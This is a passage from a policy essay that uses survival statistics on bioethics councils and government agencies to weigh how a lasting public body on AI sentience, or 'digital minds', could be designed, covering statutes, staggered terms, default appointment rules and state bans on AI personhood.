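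| Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues, US (2009) | Executive order | Yes | Adviser | President | 0 | None known | Stopped work in 2016, lapsed in 2017 |
| Human Genetics Commission, UK (1999) | Ministerial decision | No | Adviser | Ministers | 1 | Cuts to public bodies | Closed, 2012 |
| National Ethics Council, Germany (2001) | Cabinet decision | Yes | Adviser | Chancellor and cabinet | 1 | Opposition called it superfluous | Replaced by the statutory council, 2007 |
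| Bioethics Commission, Austria (2001) | Chancellor's order | No | Adviser | Chancellor | 5 | Critics outside government | Still working |
| Bioethics Council, New Zealand (2002) | Cabinet decision | No | Adviser | Ministers | 0 | Budget cuts | Closed, 2009 |

Sorting the fourteen bodies by founding instrument and then by closing date gives these totals.

| | Still working | Ended |
|---|---|---|
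| Founded by statute | 2 | 3 |
| Founded by executive decision | 2 | 7 |
| With a closing date | 0 | 8 |
| Without a closing date | 4 | 2 |

Predicting that statutory bodies survive and all others end is correct for nine of the fourteen bodies. Predicting that every body ends is correct for ten. Predicting that bodies with a closing date end and the rest survive is correct for twelve. The two exceptions are the Human Genetics Commission and New Zealand's council, which ministers closed although neither had a closing date.

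Two bodies are hard to classify. The French committee began with a decree but has had a statute for most of its life, and counting it as statutory would raise the founding instrument's score to ten. Germany's first council counts here as having a closing date because Gerhard Schröder had to extend its term in 2005. If it were classified as having no closing date, the score for closing dates would fall to eleven.

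### What fourteen cases can prove

The link between statutes and survival in the table could easily be luck. If the four survivors had been picked at random, there would have been about a 45 per cent chance that at least two came from the five bodies founded by statute. There would have been only about a 1.5 per cent chance that all four came from the six bodies without a closing date, so the link between survival and having no closing date looks much harder to explain by luck.

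But that calculation wrongly treats the fourteen bodies as independent. All seven American bodies had closing dates, and only one of the seven elsewhere did. Predicting that American bodies end and others survive would be right for eleven of the fourteen, which is nearly as accurate as predicting from closing dates. If the cause were something else that sets the United States apart, such as its presidents or its politics of abortion, the pattern would be almost the same.

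Closing dates also ended fewer bodies than the totals suggest, at most four of the eight. One of those four, Obama's commission, had stopped meeting a year before its date. Of the other four, the National Commission finished its work, officials shut down the Ethics Advisory Board and Bush's council early, and the Bundestag replaced Germany's first council.

The result also depends on which cases are included. In 1974 Congress provided for a permanent advisory council, which apparently never had any members. The council had a statutory basis and no closing date, so adding it to the table would count against both explanations.

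### Hazard rates

Political scientists have studied hundreds of government agencies at once, which makes it easier to separate one influence from another. They usually estimate a hazard rate, the chance that an existing body will end in the coming year.

If 100 councils have a hazard rate of 10 per cent a year, ten close in the first year, nine of the remaining 90 close in the second, and about 35 are left after ten years. At 5 per cent, about 60 are left. After fifty years, there would probably be none left at the higher rate and about eight at the lower. Halving the hazard rate makes a large difference over a decade, but it makes few councils permanent.

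Hazard rates also handle bodies that still exist better than average lifetimes do. Nobody knows how long the German Ethics Council will last, so calculating an average would mean leaving it out or treating it as if it ended today. A hazard model includes every year the council has survived, with no assumption about when it will end.

### American agencies

Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) compared the agencies inside US executive departments in 1923 with those of 1973. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) reports that only 27 of Kaufman's 421 agencies had ended, and that Kaufman found no difference between agencies created by statute and those created by executive action. But Kaufman's method missed any agency that began after 1923 and closed before 1973, so it made agencies look more durable than they were.

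To avoid this problem, Lewis used the US government's official directory to list 426 agencies that the government created between 1946 and 1997. He counted an agency as ended if the directory listed it as terminated, unless it had only changed its name or moved whole into another organisation. By the end of 1997, 251 of the agencies (59 per cent) had ended, although Lewis gives the figure as 62 per cent.

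He then used a Cox model, which estimates how much each characteristic changes the hazard rate when the others stay the same. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end in any given year as those created by executive action. The hazard rate was about 67 per cent higher when the president was from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created.

Designing an agency to be temporary had a larger effect on its survival than giving it a statute. Lewis's estimates imply that temporary agencies had more than three and a half times the hazard rate of termination of other agencies. His definition covers agencies set up for a limited task, which is not quite the same as having a closing date, but the result fits the pattern among the fourteen bioethics bodies.

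Lewis also wrote a related book, *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003). *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis 2004) tested whether agencies that Congress had shielded from presidents lasted longer. It used almost the same data, covering 423 agencies, of which 250 had ended. Agencies created by statute were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to last fifteen years than those created by the executive, and 20 to 30 points more likely to last fifty.

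Other protections also helped. Lewis estimated that agencies with rules on the party balance of their leaders were more than twice as likely as others to last fifty years. Fixed terms for leaders raised the chance from about 25 per cent to 35 per cent, although the statistical evidence was weaker.

His definition of an ending affects how these results apply to bioethics. When the government created the Drug Enforcement Administration, it closed four smaller narcotics agencies, and he counted all four as ended even though drug enforcement was growing. By the same rule, Germany's first ethics council probably ended in 2007, although its successor did much the same work. But a body would count as surviving even if a government had replaced its members to change its advice.

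*Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) reanalysed the data without the temporary agencies, which left 398 agencies and 227 endings, and separated the different kinds of executive creation. Its Cox estimates imply that agencies created by statute had about a third of the hazard rate of those created by a president's executive order. Agencies created by a department's own order had about two-thirds of that rate.

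The risk also changed with age, starting low, peaking at about five years and then declining, although the article's conclusion puts the peak at twelve. Carpenter and Lewis argue that politicians need time to find out whether an agency will disappoint them, and hesitate to close it because closure is costly and hard to reverse. None of the three presidential bioethics commissions lasted eight years, so if the risk peaks at about five years, they existed mostly during the riskiest period.

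### British agencies

*Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism* (Greasley and Hanretty, 2014) follows 723 arm's-length bodies from 1985 to 2008 in the UK, where ministers usually control parliament. Advisory bodies were the largest group, which makes this sample more relevant to ethics councils than the American samples.

The study treated a body as ended when it was missing from the government's published lists for two consecutive years, and checked each case against parliamentary records and news reports. Mergers and replacements counted as endings. Among the bodies that ended, the median lifespan was ten years. In its Cox model, regulators had a lower hazard rate than other bodies, and bodies with executive functions and their own legal personality had a lower hazard rate than purely advisory ones.

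Greasley and Hanretty found that a change of governing party did not raise the risk of termination, which is surprising because a new British government with a majority can repeal almost anything. But the period they studied, 1985 to 2008, included only one such change, Labour's win in 1997. They also measured yearly policy shifts from budget speeches, which gave them more variation, but their result is still weak evidence about the effect of a change of government.

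The study tested how a body's purpose, organisational type and political surroundings affected its survival, but did not directly compare statutory bodies with non-statutory ones. Bodies with executive functions often need legislation, so statutes may account for some of the survival advantage the study found for them. The study's model was also only moderately good at prediction. It identified the longer-lasting of two bodies about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

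*The Politics of Agency Death*, by James, Petrovsky and colleagues, applied similar survival models to UK executive agencies between 1989 and 2012. These agencies deliver services for government departments. Ministers tended to end agencies that previous ministers had created, especially those that received a lot of media attention. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to end than those that met them, and the replacements performed no better. Agencies that depended less on the government's budget had some protection.

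Ministers normally set up executive agencies without legislation, so this sample is also of little use for testing the effect of a statute. The main lesson for ethics councils is that good work may not protect them from closure. The results also suggest that a change of minister can matter even when the governing party stays the same. For example, Theresa May's Conservative government founded the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, and Rishi Sunak's, also Conservative, let the centre's advisory board close.

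### The selection problem

Legislatures tend to give statutes to bodies they already support, and such bodies would probably last longer than others even without a statute. Because of this selection effect, longer survival among statutory bodies would not by itself show that the statute was the cause.

Germany is the clearest example among the fourteen bodies. Angela Merkel's government kept an ethics council for well over a year before establishing a similar one by statute. No later government has seriously wanted to end that council, so its long life is little evidence of what the statute contributed. France's council also began without a statute, operating under a decree for eleven years before it got one.

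A national bioethics body can build up considerable support before it starts work. Fuchs reports that the Belgian state and its language communities took ten years to agree on a national bioethics committee, which began work in 1996. The agreement gave the committee broader political backing than an American president's commission ever had. If the committee lasts, that backing will be an obvious explanation, whatever the committee's legal form.

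Lewis tried to address the selection problem by controlling for the politics at each agency's creation, such as whether the president and Congress belonged to different parties. Statutory agencies still tended to last longer. But he had no measure of how strongly outside groups supported each agency, which he acknowledged would have been better than the measures he used. His results make it less likely that selection explains all of the difference, but he could not rule out that it explains much of it.

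The best evidence that statutes themselves help bodies last, and don't just go to bodies with strong political support, also comes from Germany. The Bundestag's ethics board, which had no statute, lapsed in 2009, while the German Ethics Council, which had one, continued. The two had started with similar political support, so the difference in legal form probably mattered, though the board was also weaker and less useful.

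### Regulators and advisers

Regulators may last longer than advisory bodies because governments need someone to do the regulators' work. The best support for this comes from Britain, where the 2010 coalition government reviewed the HFEA, a regulator, and the Human Genetics Commission, an advisory body, in the same year. It kept the HFEA and closed the commission.

Lewis found a similar pattern among American agencies. Regulatory agencies had an estimated 48 per cent chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 25 per cent for other agencies, even after he allowed for whether they had a statute. Greasley and Hanretty suggest that closing a regulator damages a government's reputation, because investors and the public may conclude that it is going back on its promises.

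The coalition also considered closing the Food Standards Agency in 2010. It kept the agency but moved food labelling to ministers' departments. When horse meat was later found in ready meals sold as beef, parliament's spending watchdog and a committee chair linked the scandal to the reforms. The agency's survival fits the theory, but a government can evidently keep a regulator and still take away powers it dislikes.

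The French committee is the strongest evidence against this explanation, because it is older than the HFEA and has never licensed anything. By 2005 it had published 80 opinions, and in 2003 Jacques Chirac, a president from the right, gave a speech for its twentieth anniversary. The explanation also cannot explain why some advisory bodies lasted for decades and others for a few years, since only one of the fourteen bodies is a full regulator.

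### Coalitions and presidents

In the United States, a new president can replace his predecessor's advisers at once. In Germany and Austria, the party that founded a council often stays in government after an election or returns as a coalition partner. The best example is Merkel's first government, in which her party governed with the Social Democrats, who had created the council her party had attacked.

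New Zealand's council is the strongest evidence that coalitions don't protect councils, because the National Party closed it while relying partly on the Māori Party's votes. The Human Genetics Commission also closed under a coalition. In both cases the founding party was completely out of government, so a council's protection seems to come from having its founder still in government rather than from a coalition itself.

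The American studies support the same conclusion, since agencies were safest when their supporters still held some power. Lewis found that an agency's hazard rate was about twice as high when the president's party also controlled Congress, and more than three times as high when that party had replaced a rival that controlled both branches when the agency began.

This could explain much of the difference between the American commissions and the councils in Germany and Austria. It works less well for Britain, where the HFEA survived after the Conservatives, who had founded it, lost office completely to Labour in 1997.

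### Abortion

American bioethics has been closely tied to the dispute over abortion, which divides the two main parties. A commission chosen by one president can therefore look partisan to the next. The best evidence for this explanation is the Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee, whose overseers in Congress deadlocked over abortion.

The President's Commission is the best counterexample to the claim that abortion ended these bodies, because it largely avoided the subject and Congress still let it expire. Officials closed the Ethics Advisory Board in 1980 over money and supposed duplication, so abortion does not explain its end very well either. Abortion better explains why nobody replaced that board afterwards.

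The HFEA has also survived while dealing with embryos every day. British parties do not divide over embryo research as American parties do over abortion, and two governments that wanted to abolish the HFEA still meant to keep its licensing system. The subject seems to threaten a body's survival when it divides the parties that take turns in power.

### Organised users

Some bodies have users who will defend them. The HFEA is the best example, because doctors and research funders opposed the coalition's plan to abolish it and could explain in detail what would go wrong.

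Bodies can also defend themselves. Dommett and Skelcher examined twelve UK agencies that faced reform between 2010 and 2013 and identified three types of defence: the technical expert, the network node and the marginal adaptor. The HFEA's approach resembles marginal adaptation, since it had already cut its costs by a quarter when ministers decided to keep it. Small councils would find this harder because they have few costs to cut.

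But a body's users cannot always save it, and they do not always want to. American scientists who wanted federal money for IVF research needed the Ethics Advisory Board, but the government never restored it. In Britain, the plan to abolish the HFEA had the support of the society that represents many of the professionals it regulates.

None of the large studies tests this explanation well. Carpenter and Lewis point out that to test it, researchers would have to measure each agency's support from interest groups in every year of its life, which comes to more than 6,500 years across all the agencies.

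### From agencies to advisory councils

The American estimates come entirely from organisations unlike a bioethics council. Lewis excluded bodies whose only function was advice, and he and Carpenter did the same in their joint article. These studies therefore do not show that a statute would halve an ethics council's risk of closure.

The legal mechanism should carry over from agencies to councils, since a president needs Congress to repeal a statute whatever the size of the body it created. Changes of government should matter for councils too, probably more than for agencies, because councils produce opinions, which a new government may dislike.

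A small council costs almost nothing to close, but an agency has staff to compensate and programmes that someone else must run. Carpenter and Lewis found that American agencies were less likely to be closed when the government had a large budget deficit, which they explained by the short-term cost of closing them. By contrast, New Zealand's environment minister cited a gap in his budget as a reason to close the Bioethics Council, and the ministry saved money in the same year.

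In Britain, Greasley and Hanretty found that heavily indebted governments closed more public bodies. They measured debt rather than the yearly deficit, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. Their sample also included many small advisory bodies, which may partly explain the difference. Financial strain on a government probably increases an ethics council's risk of closure.

A council's structure may also be a disadvantage. Lewis found that American agencies run by a board or commission ended at about twice the rate of those with a single head, after he controlled for their other characteristics, though he excluded purely advisory commissions. Small size may matter less than expected, since agencies without their own line in the federal budget were not clearly more likely to end than agencies with one.

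The biggest difficulty is defining survival. Carpenter and Lewis counted only formal endings, so an agency that had become ineffective but still existed in law counted as a survivor. They considered such cases rare, but these cases are common among American advisory committees, and many inactive committees still exist only because a statute requires them. Applying the same rule to councils would make statutes look far more useful than they are.

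A statute without a closing date probably lowers an advisory council's risk of abolition, perhaps by as much as it does for agencies. It probably has less effect on whether the council keeps working, though nobody has measured that effect.

### What a statute changes

A statute mainly makes abolition slower and more public. New Zealand's government announced the end of its Bioethics Council five days after the opposition warned of it, while the HFEA's supporters had more than two years to argue against its abolition.

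Such a delay protects a council only if somebody uses it to oppose abolition. Parliament or Congress can debate a bill to abolish a council and then pass it, and a government with a large majority may not mind the debate. The main obstacle to abolition is therefore the political time it takes, which matters more to a government that wants to save a little money than to one determined to silence its critics.

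A government that does not want a bioethics debate can let the body decline without repealing its statute. The Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee had a statute but ended without a usable budget, and the German Ethics Council seems to have gone about half a year without most of its members. A statute also cannot ensure that a government keeps responding to the body. The US health department began to ignore its legal duty to answer the National Commission after the commission closed.

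## Designing an ethics body for digital minds

No government appears to have created a public body to examine whether AI systems can have experiences or interests that matter morally. Several academics think governments should prepare for the question. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) describes Jonathan Birch's proposal for dedicated sentience committees to assess claims about non-human minds. Birch, who led the UK review of sentience in octopuses and crabs, argues that governments should take precautions once there is credible evidence that a being might feel, without waiting for proof.

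Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued in 2024 that AI companies and governments should start work on AI welfare right away, according to *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025). They recommended acknowledging that AI welfare is important and difficult, testing advanced systems for signs of consciousness or agency, and adopting policies based on the results. A company could do all of this alone, but it would be judging its own products.

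Rost scored 31 jurisdictions on how ready they were for artificial sentience in December 2025. The UK came first with 49 out of 100, partly because of its Animal Sentience Committee. The average score for institutional engagement, which includes dedicated public bodies, was about 20. The scores are rough. Language models produced the first versions, which reviewers then revised, and the Netherlands' score ranged from 30 to 50 between runs.

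The closest current proposal in the US Congress is Senators Cruz and Warnock's Commission on Human Dignity. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act* (2026), a one-page summary of their bill, explains that the government has no institution for the deeper ethical questions that AI raises. But the bill, the U.S. Senate's *Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act* (2026), would require the commission to defend the human person, "understood as unique, embodied, and endowed with a rational and moral nature". The commission would study AI mainly as a possible threat to people. A member who suspected that an AI system could suffer might say so in a dissent, but the commission would have no duty to investigate.

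### Laws against AI personhood

Some American states have legislated against legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), an opinion article also by Rost. Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law that excludes AI, software and "any type of machine" from the legal definition of "person". FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025) records votes of 93 to 2 and 26 to 6 in the two chambers.

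In Oklahoma, a similar bill passed the House 94 to 2 but stalled in the Senate. Its sponsor told reporters he would look at bringing back some of his ideas, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would go further, declaring AI systems nonsentient as well as barring them from personhood.

The sponsors' reasons vary. Tennessee sponsors mentioned AI chief executives, chatbots on election ballots and deaths linked to AI companions, according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). Evans (2025), in *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*, reports that the Ohio sponsor wants to stop people and companies from blaming an AI system for harm they caused. When asked how he knew that AI would never have inner experience, he answered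 that humans bear God's image. A Washington legislator was reacting to a local vote that gave a river legal rights, and his bill covers AI along with weather and astronomical objects.

A law can deny personhood without denying sentience. Most countries do not treat animals as legal persons, yet they protect animals' welfare by law. A council on digital minds could work without contradiction under a law like Tennessee's, which denies personhood. Under a law like Ohio's, which also denies sentience, a state council would be studying a question the legislature had already answered. State laws would not bind a federal council, but votes of 93 to 2 suggest that few American politicians would take political risks to support one.

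Opposition also comes from outside the Republican Party. *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution* (Will, Lucius and Bradford, 2026) reports that a coalition of labour unions, faith groups and AI researchers has issued a declaration demanding "No AI Personhood". Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, has warned that legal rights might prevent people from shutting down dangerous systems. Move to Amend, which campaigns against constitutional rights for corporations, also rejects them for AI in its *Statement on Personhood for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

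The public may be more sympathetic to welfare protection than these campaigns suggest. Rost cites a US survey in which 38 per cent of adults supported legal rights for sentient AI. He also reports that *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) found support among both AI researchers and the public for welfare protections for potentially sentient systems. These answers concern AI that is or might be sentient, and respondents may still doubt that any such system exists.

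### Five designs

A government, or people outside it, could set up an ethics body for digital minds in at least five ways. The table compares how vulnerable each would be to abolition, lapse, loss of funding, unfilled seats, capture and being ignored.

| | Presidential or ministerial commission | Advisory council with a permanent statute | Ethics duty inside a licensing regulator | Council hosted by a national academy | Independent council |
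|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abolition | A new order or decision | A new act | A new act, plus someone to take over the licences | The academy decides | Its trustees or funders decide |
| Lapse | After two years in the US, unless renewed | None | None | When its project or contract ends | When its grants end |
| Loss of money | Host ministry can cut it | Legislature can cut it | Fees help, but licensing may take priority | Depends on the academy's own income | Depends on donors |
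| Empty seats | Likely under an uninterested successor | Likely if two sides must agree | Ethics posts may stay empty while licensing continues | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Capture by appointment | Easy | Slow, if terms are staggered and protected | Possible through the regulator's board | Hard for a government | Hard for a government, easier for donors |
| Being ignored | Unlikely under its founder, likely afterwards | Possible, though ministers may have to reply | Hard in licensing decisions | Possible, unless the government asked for the work | Easy |
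| Speed of creation | Months | About two years or more | Several years | Months | Months, once it has money |
| Access to government | Close, while its founder governs | Good, if the act requires replies | Direct, within its own powers | Moderate | Only through persuasion |

A licensing regulator looks strong in the table, but neither the UK nor the US has a general licensing system for AI models, so a legislature would have to create one. The legislature might start with a narrow licence for experiments that deliberately try to produce conscious states in a machine. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed a global moratorium on such work until 2050, and licensing it would be a milder restriction. The British fertility regulator survived partly because clinics needed a licence from it every year. A scheme that covered only a handful of experiments would have few licence holders to defend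 it. Ministers could also drop the ethics duty while keeping the rest of the regulator.

An academy has scientific authority, and a government cannot easily choose its members. But academy committees often write one report and then disband, so a standing council would need steady funding. An independent council like Nuffield has more freedom, but the people most willing to fund one for digital minds would be those who already believe that digital minds matter, followed perhaps by AI companies. Opponents could then dismiss the council as a lobby.

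The statutory advisory council seems the best single choice for a country whose legislature will pass a neutral act. Its main weaknesses are its appointments and the risk that it will be ignored, and good drafting can reduce both. An academy or charity could run a smaller group alongside it. If the government later stopped the council from working, the group could continue and might take on some of the council's members.

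### Counting the seats

How fast a government can capture a council depends mostly on the council's size and how often its seats fall vacant. Suppose a council has twelve members who serve staggered six-year terms, so that two seats fall vacant each year. A government that fills every vacancy will have chosen half the members after three years and will gain a majority during the fourth.

If a council has *n* seats with evenly staggered terms of *T* years, a government that fills every vacancy chooses *n* × *t* / *T* members in *t* years, up to a maximum of *n*. On a twelve-seat council, a government in office for four years would choose all twelve members if terms lasted four years, but only four if they lasted twelve.

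| Rule for filling the twelve seats | Members the government's side has chosen after four years |
|---|---|
| Government fills every vacancy | 8 |
| Legislature fills half the vacancies | 4 |
| Legislature fills half, and the government's parties control those choices | 8 |
| Legislature fills half, and the opposition controls half of those choices | 6 |
| Government may dismiss members at will | 12 |

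The third row describes the usual position in parliamentary systems such as Germany's. For split appointments to work there, the act would need to reserve some of the legislature's choices for opposition parties. The last row shows why staggered terms do little without protection from dismissal. Resignations and deaths also give a government extra seats to fill.

If the first twelve members all served six-year terms, they would all leave together. To stagger their departures, two could serve for one year, two for two years, and so on up to six, with lots deciding who gets which term. This also limits the founding government's advantage. If one term ended every six months instead, a quarter of its appointees would have left after about eighteen months.

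The Cruz–Warnock bill does not stagger terms in this way. All 17 members would serve five-year terms, and the commission would close on 1 October 2032, so the first members would serve for most or all of its life. The president would choose five members, and leaders in Congress would choose the other twelve, six for each party. The president's party would therefore have eleven places and the other party six, whoever controlled Congress.

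Julian Jonker, who teaches business ethics at the Wharton School, worried that the commission might be "fairly partisan" because one party controlled the whole government, according to States Newsroom's *Bipartisan US Senate proposal on AI ethics panel good step but incomplete* (2026). Given the seat count, divided government would probably not solve the problem. Presidents could improve the balance by choosing members from outside both parties, but the bill does not require them to.

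### Empty seats and a default rule

Split appointments can also leave seats empty. Suppose the government and the legislature each fill one of the council's two yearly vacancies, and the council needs seven members for a quorum. If the legislature deadlocks for four years, four of the twelve seats are empty and the government has chosen four of the eight remaining members, which is half of the working council instead of a third. If neither side appoints anyone, only six members remain after three years and the council cannot meet.

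The Cruz–Warnock commission could fail in this way before it started. A seat would stay vacant until whoever was responsible for filling it acted. The commission would need nine members for a quorum, and it would have only eight if the president filled none of his five seats and the Speaker of the House filled none of the four that he formally appoints. The bill lets members stay on after their terms until successors arrive, but that wouldn't help a commission that had never had a quorum.

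A default rule would give each side less reason to delay appointments. The act could give each side 90 days to fill its seat. If one side missed the deadline, the other would have 90 days to choose someone, and if it also missed its deadline, the national academy of sciences would choose. The outgoing member would stay until the seat was filled, for up to a year.

Under this rule, a side that delays may lose the choice to its rivals. If one party controls both sides and wants the council to fail, the academy fills the seat.

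In the United States, an academy could probably choose the members of an advisory council but not those of a regulator, since the Constitution restricts who may appoint officials with federal powers. An academy also has its own views and interests, so it should choose members only as a last resort.

### Model provisions

Several of the council's other weaknesses would also depend on the wording of its act. The table lists six provisions, none of which would stop a legislature determined to close the council.

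| Subject | What the act would provide | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | No closing date; an outside review every seven years, after which the council continues unless the legislature passes a new act | A review gives opponents an occasion to attack |
| Terms | One six-year term; dismissal only for serious misconduct or incapacity | American courts might not uphold the limit on dismissal |
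| Recurring task | An assessment of leading AI systems every two years, and an opinion before any bill on AI's legal status | The legislature can drop the second step in the bill itself |
| Reply | The responsible minister answers each report within three months, giving reasons for any refusal | A minister can refuse in a few lines |
| Money | A separate budget line that the legislature sets, if possible for several years at a time | A hostile majority can cut it |
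| Remit | Whether computer-based systems have morally important experiences or interests, with no assumption about the answer | Opponents may still see the council as a campaign for AI rights |

A sunset clause requires the council's supporters to win another vote to keep it open, but a review does not. According to States Newsroom, the closing date in the Cruz–Warnock bill would allow Congress to reconsider the commission's function and effectiveness, but a review would allow that too. The bill authorises $2 million a year only through fiscal year 2031, which ends a year before the commission would close. Congress could still fund the last year, but the commission would have to ask for the money while preparing to shut down.

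With single terms, the council would lose good members after six years. But members who hope for reappointment have a reason to please whoever decides on it, which could be a serious problem on a subject where the government may want a particular answer. A longer single term would keep more experience on the council and further slow any government's capture of it.

The recurring assessment would give the council useful work even when ministers asked it nothing. Researchers have begun to develop methods for this. In 2023 Butlin and colleagues compared AI systems with six scientific theories of consciousness and found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems. A newer tool, the Digital Consciousness Model, combines several theories and lets researchers update the result as systems change. The council could apply such methods to the main systems every two years and publish where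 the theories disagreed.

Legislatures could also link the assessments to personhood bans. In The Regulatory Review, Rost suggests that a review of these laws should be compulsory if a body such as the US National Academies finds that the science has materially changed. A council on digital minds could make this finding instead. Supporters of the bans would keep them for the time being, and the council would gain an official function that those supporters had accepted. But they might refuse this arrangement because a review could lead to repeal.

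The council would need information from companies as well as from ministries, because much of the relevant evidence belongs to AI developers. Anthropic, for example, published a welfare assessment of its model Claude Opus 4.6 that included interviews with the model before release, as Will and colleagues report. The Cruz–Warnock bill would require federal agencies, but not companies, to answer the commission's requests. An act could require large developers to share their welfare assessments in confidence. Without that requirement, the council would depend on what companies chose to publish about their own products.

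The body's need for expertise could also conflict with its independence. The bioethicist Vardit Ravitsky, who supports the Cruz–Warnock commission, recommended inviting AI developers to take part because the other members would need to understand the technology. Having developers give evidence and advise the staff would be safer than letting them vote, since a finding that an AI system might suffer could cost their employers a great deal.

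### A neutral remit

The act could instruct the council "to examine whether any computer-based system has, or may come to have, experiences or interests that matter morally, and to advise on what follows". This wording allows the council to conclude that no such system exists, and to give advice while the answer is uncertain, as it probably will be most of the time.

The words "or interests" matter because philosophers disagree about whether a system must be conscious to deserve moral consideration. *Artificial Persons* (2026) lists several who think it might not have to be. Ladak, for instance, suggests that sufficiently complex preferences and goals might be enough. A remit limited to consciousness would settle this dispute in advance. "Computer-based system" is broader than "artificial intelligence", so it covers simulated brains. In early 2026 the company Eon Systems was reported to have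 put an emulation of a fly's brain into a virtual environment, and a council on digital minds should be able to discuss it.

The council should also examine the harm that false beliefs about AI can do to people. Some people form close relationships with chatbots, and companies might claim that their systems have rights in order to avoid regulation or liability. Sceptics have good reason to want official advice on both. Including these subjects would make the council more useful and more credibly neutral, though it might also let a government steer all the work towards human concerns. The requirement to assess AI systems every two years would limit that risk.

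### The case against a lasting body

One objection to a permanent council is that it could entrench a mistake. If the council announced in 2030 that computers cannot feel, ministries and universities might treat the question as closed, even though its advice was not binding. The Regulatory Review describes how this happened to American gun research. In 1996 Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control from using its money to promote gun control. The law did not ban research, but funding for it fell by 96 per cent and took more than two decades to recover. A council that attributed feelings to machines too readily could also do harm, for example by making companies hesitate to shut down a dangerous system.

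This is a good argument against giving the council a fixed position, but a weaker one against having a council. Laws that declare AI nonsentient entrench an answer, whereas a council with changing members and a regular assessment has to reconsider the question. Dissenting opinions would also help, because a later council could start from them. Members may still be reluctant to contradict their predecessors, so the outside review should check whether the council has taken new evidence seriously.

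Single six-year terms limit how long a council can stay captured. Apart from any short extensions, every member chosen by a government will have left within six years of its defeat, so capture could last for decades only if friendly appointments continued for that long. But protected terms also make a captured council slower to repair. If one government has filled eight seats, a successor that controls half the vacancies can choose only four members in its first four years. A country that wants protection from a hostile government has to accept this delay.

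It may also be too early to set up such a body. Rost's answer draws on the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that a new technology is easiest to govern before anyone knows what rules it needs. He cites a median estimate from 67 specialists of a 20 per cent chance that digital minds will be created by 2030, and estimates from a survey of 582 AI researchers of a 25 to 30 per cent chance of AI with subjective experience by 2034. He compares these odds with those that justify preparing for pandemics.

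The comparison with pandemics is generous, because pandemics have happened before and nobody can reliably check forecasts about machine experience. Rost acknowledges that preparation could make premature claims about AI sentience seem normal. A more convincing reply is that the science may never be ready in the sense the objection requires. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel expects competing theories of consciousness to imply contradictory conclusions about the same system. Bioethics councils have worked for decades without settling the moral status of the embryo. A small council also costs little, at about $2 million a year, even if it proves unnecessary.

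A government that accepts only part of this could appoint a temporary commission to write one thorough report. That would suit a question with a stable answer, but AI systems change so quickly that the report might soon be out of date, and a new commission would have to recruit members and staff again.

### Who would defend the council

Doctors and research funders defended Britain's fertility regulator, but a council on digital minds would have no patients or clinics to defend it. If an AI system protested against the council's closure, many people would suspect that its developer had trained it to.

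The council would have some human supporters. Will and colleagues list research groups at New York University and Cambridge, along with several small non-profits. These groups could provide evidence and write to newspapers, but they lack the influence of the medical profession. AI companies have more influence, though they might prefer no council if its advice threatened their business. People who are attached to AI companions could become a large group of supporters, but their involvement might deter cautious politicians.

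The council would be safer from closure if it also did practical work for people. The lowest scores in Rost's index, averaging about 17 out of 100, were for the readiness of professions such as medicine, law and teaching. He describes therapists whose patients grieve when a company shuts down or alters an AI companion, and teachers whose pupils attribute feelings to classroom software. The council could publish guidance for both. Professional bodies that used this guidance would have a reason to object if a minister tried to close the council, although they could probably manage without the guidance more easily than a clinic can without a licence.

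### Starting by executive decision

A minister could appoint a council within months and ask the legislature for a statute later. France and Germany both did this with their bioethics councils. Legislators could then correct mistakes in the council's design before making it permanent, and they might find it easier to support a council that had already shown what it was for by publishing sensible reports.

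But governments often never put an existing council into statute. New Zealand's government considered a statute for its Bioethics Council, and British ministers intended one for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, but neither body got one. A government has little reason to use parliamentary time on a council that already works, and by the time an election threatens the council, it may be too late to legislate. The founding decision should therefore commit the government to introducing a bill within two years, and the minister should consult the opposition about the first members. In the United States, the bill would be due at about the time of the first renewal.

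A bill also carries the risk that legislators who dislike the idea of digital minds could amend it to declare that no AI system can be sentient, or to limit the council to protecting human dignity. A permanent statute of that kind might be worse than none, because it would create an official body that could not examine whether AI systems can be sentient. Where legislators vote against AI personhood by margins as wide as those in Tennessee, supporters may do better to start with an academy or an independent council and wait for a legislature that will accept neutral wording.

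Some countries may not need a new body at first. The German Ethics Council, for example, could take up digital minds without a change in the law, although it would probably need members or advisers who understand how AI systems work.
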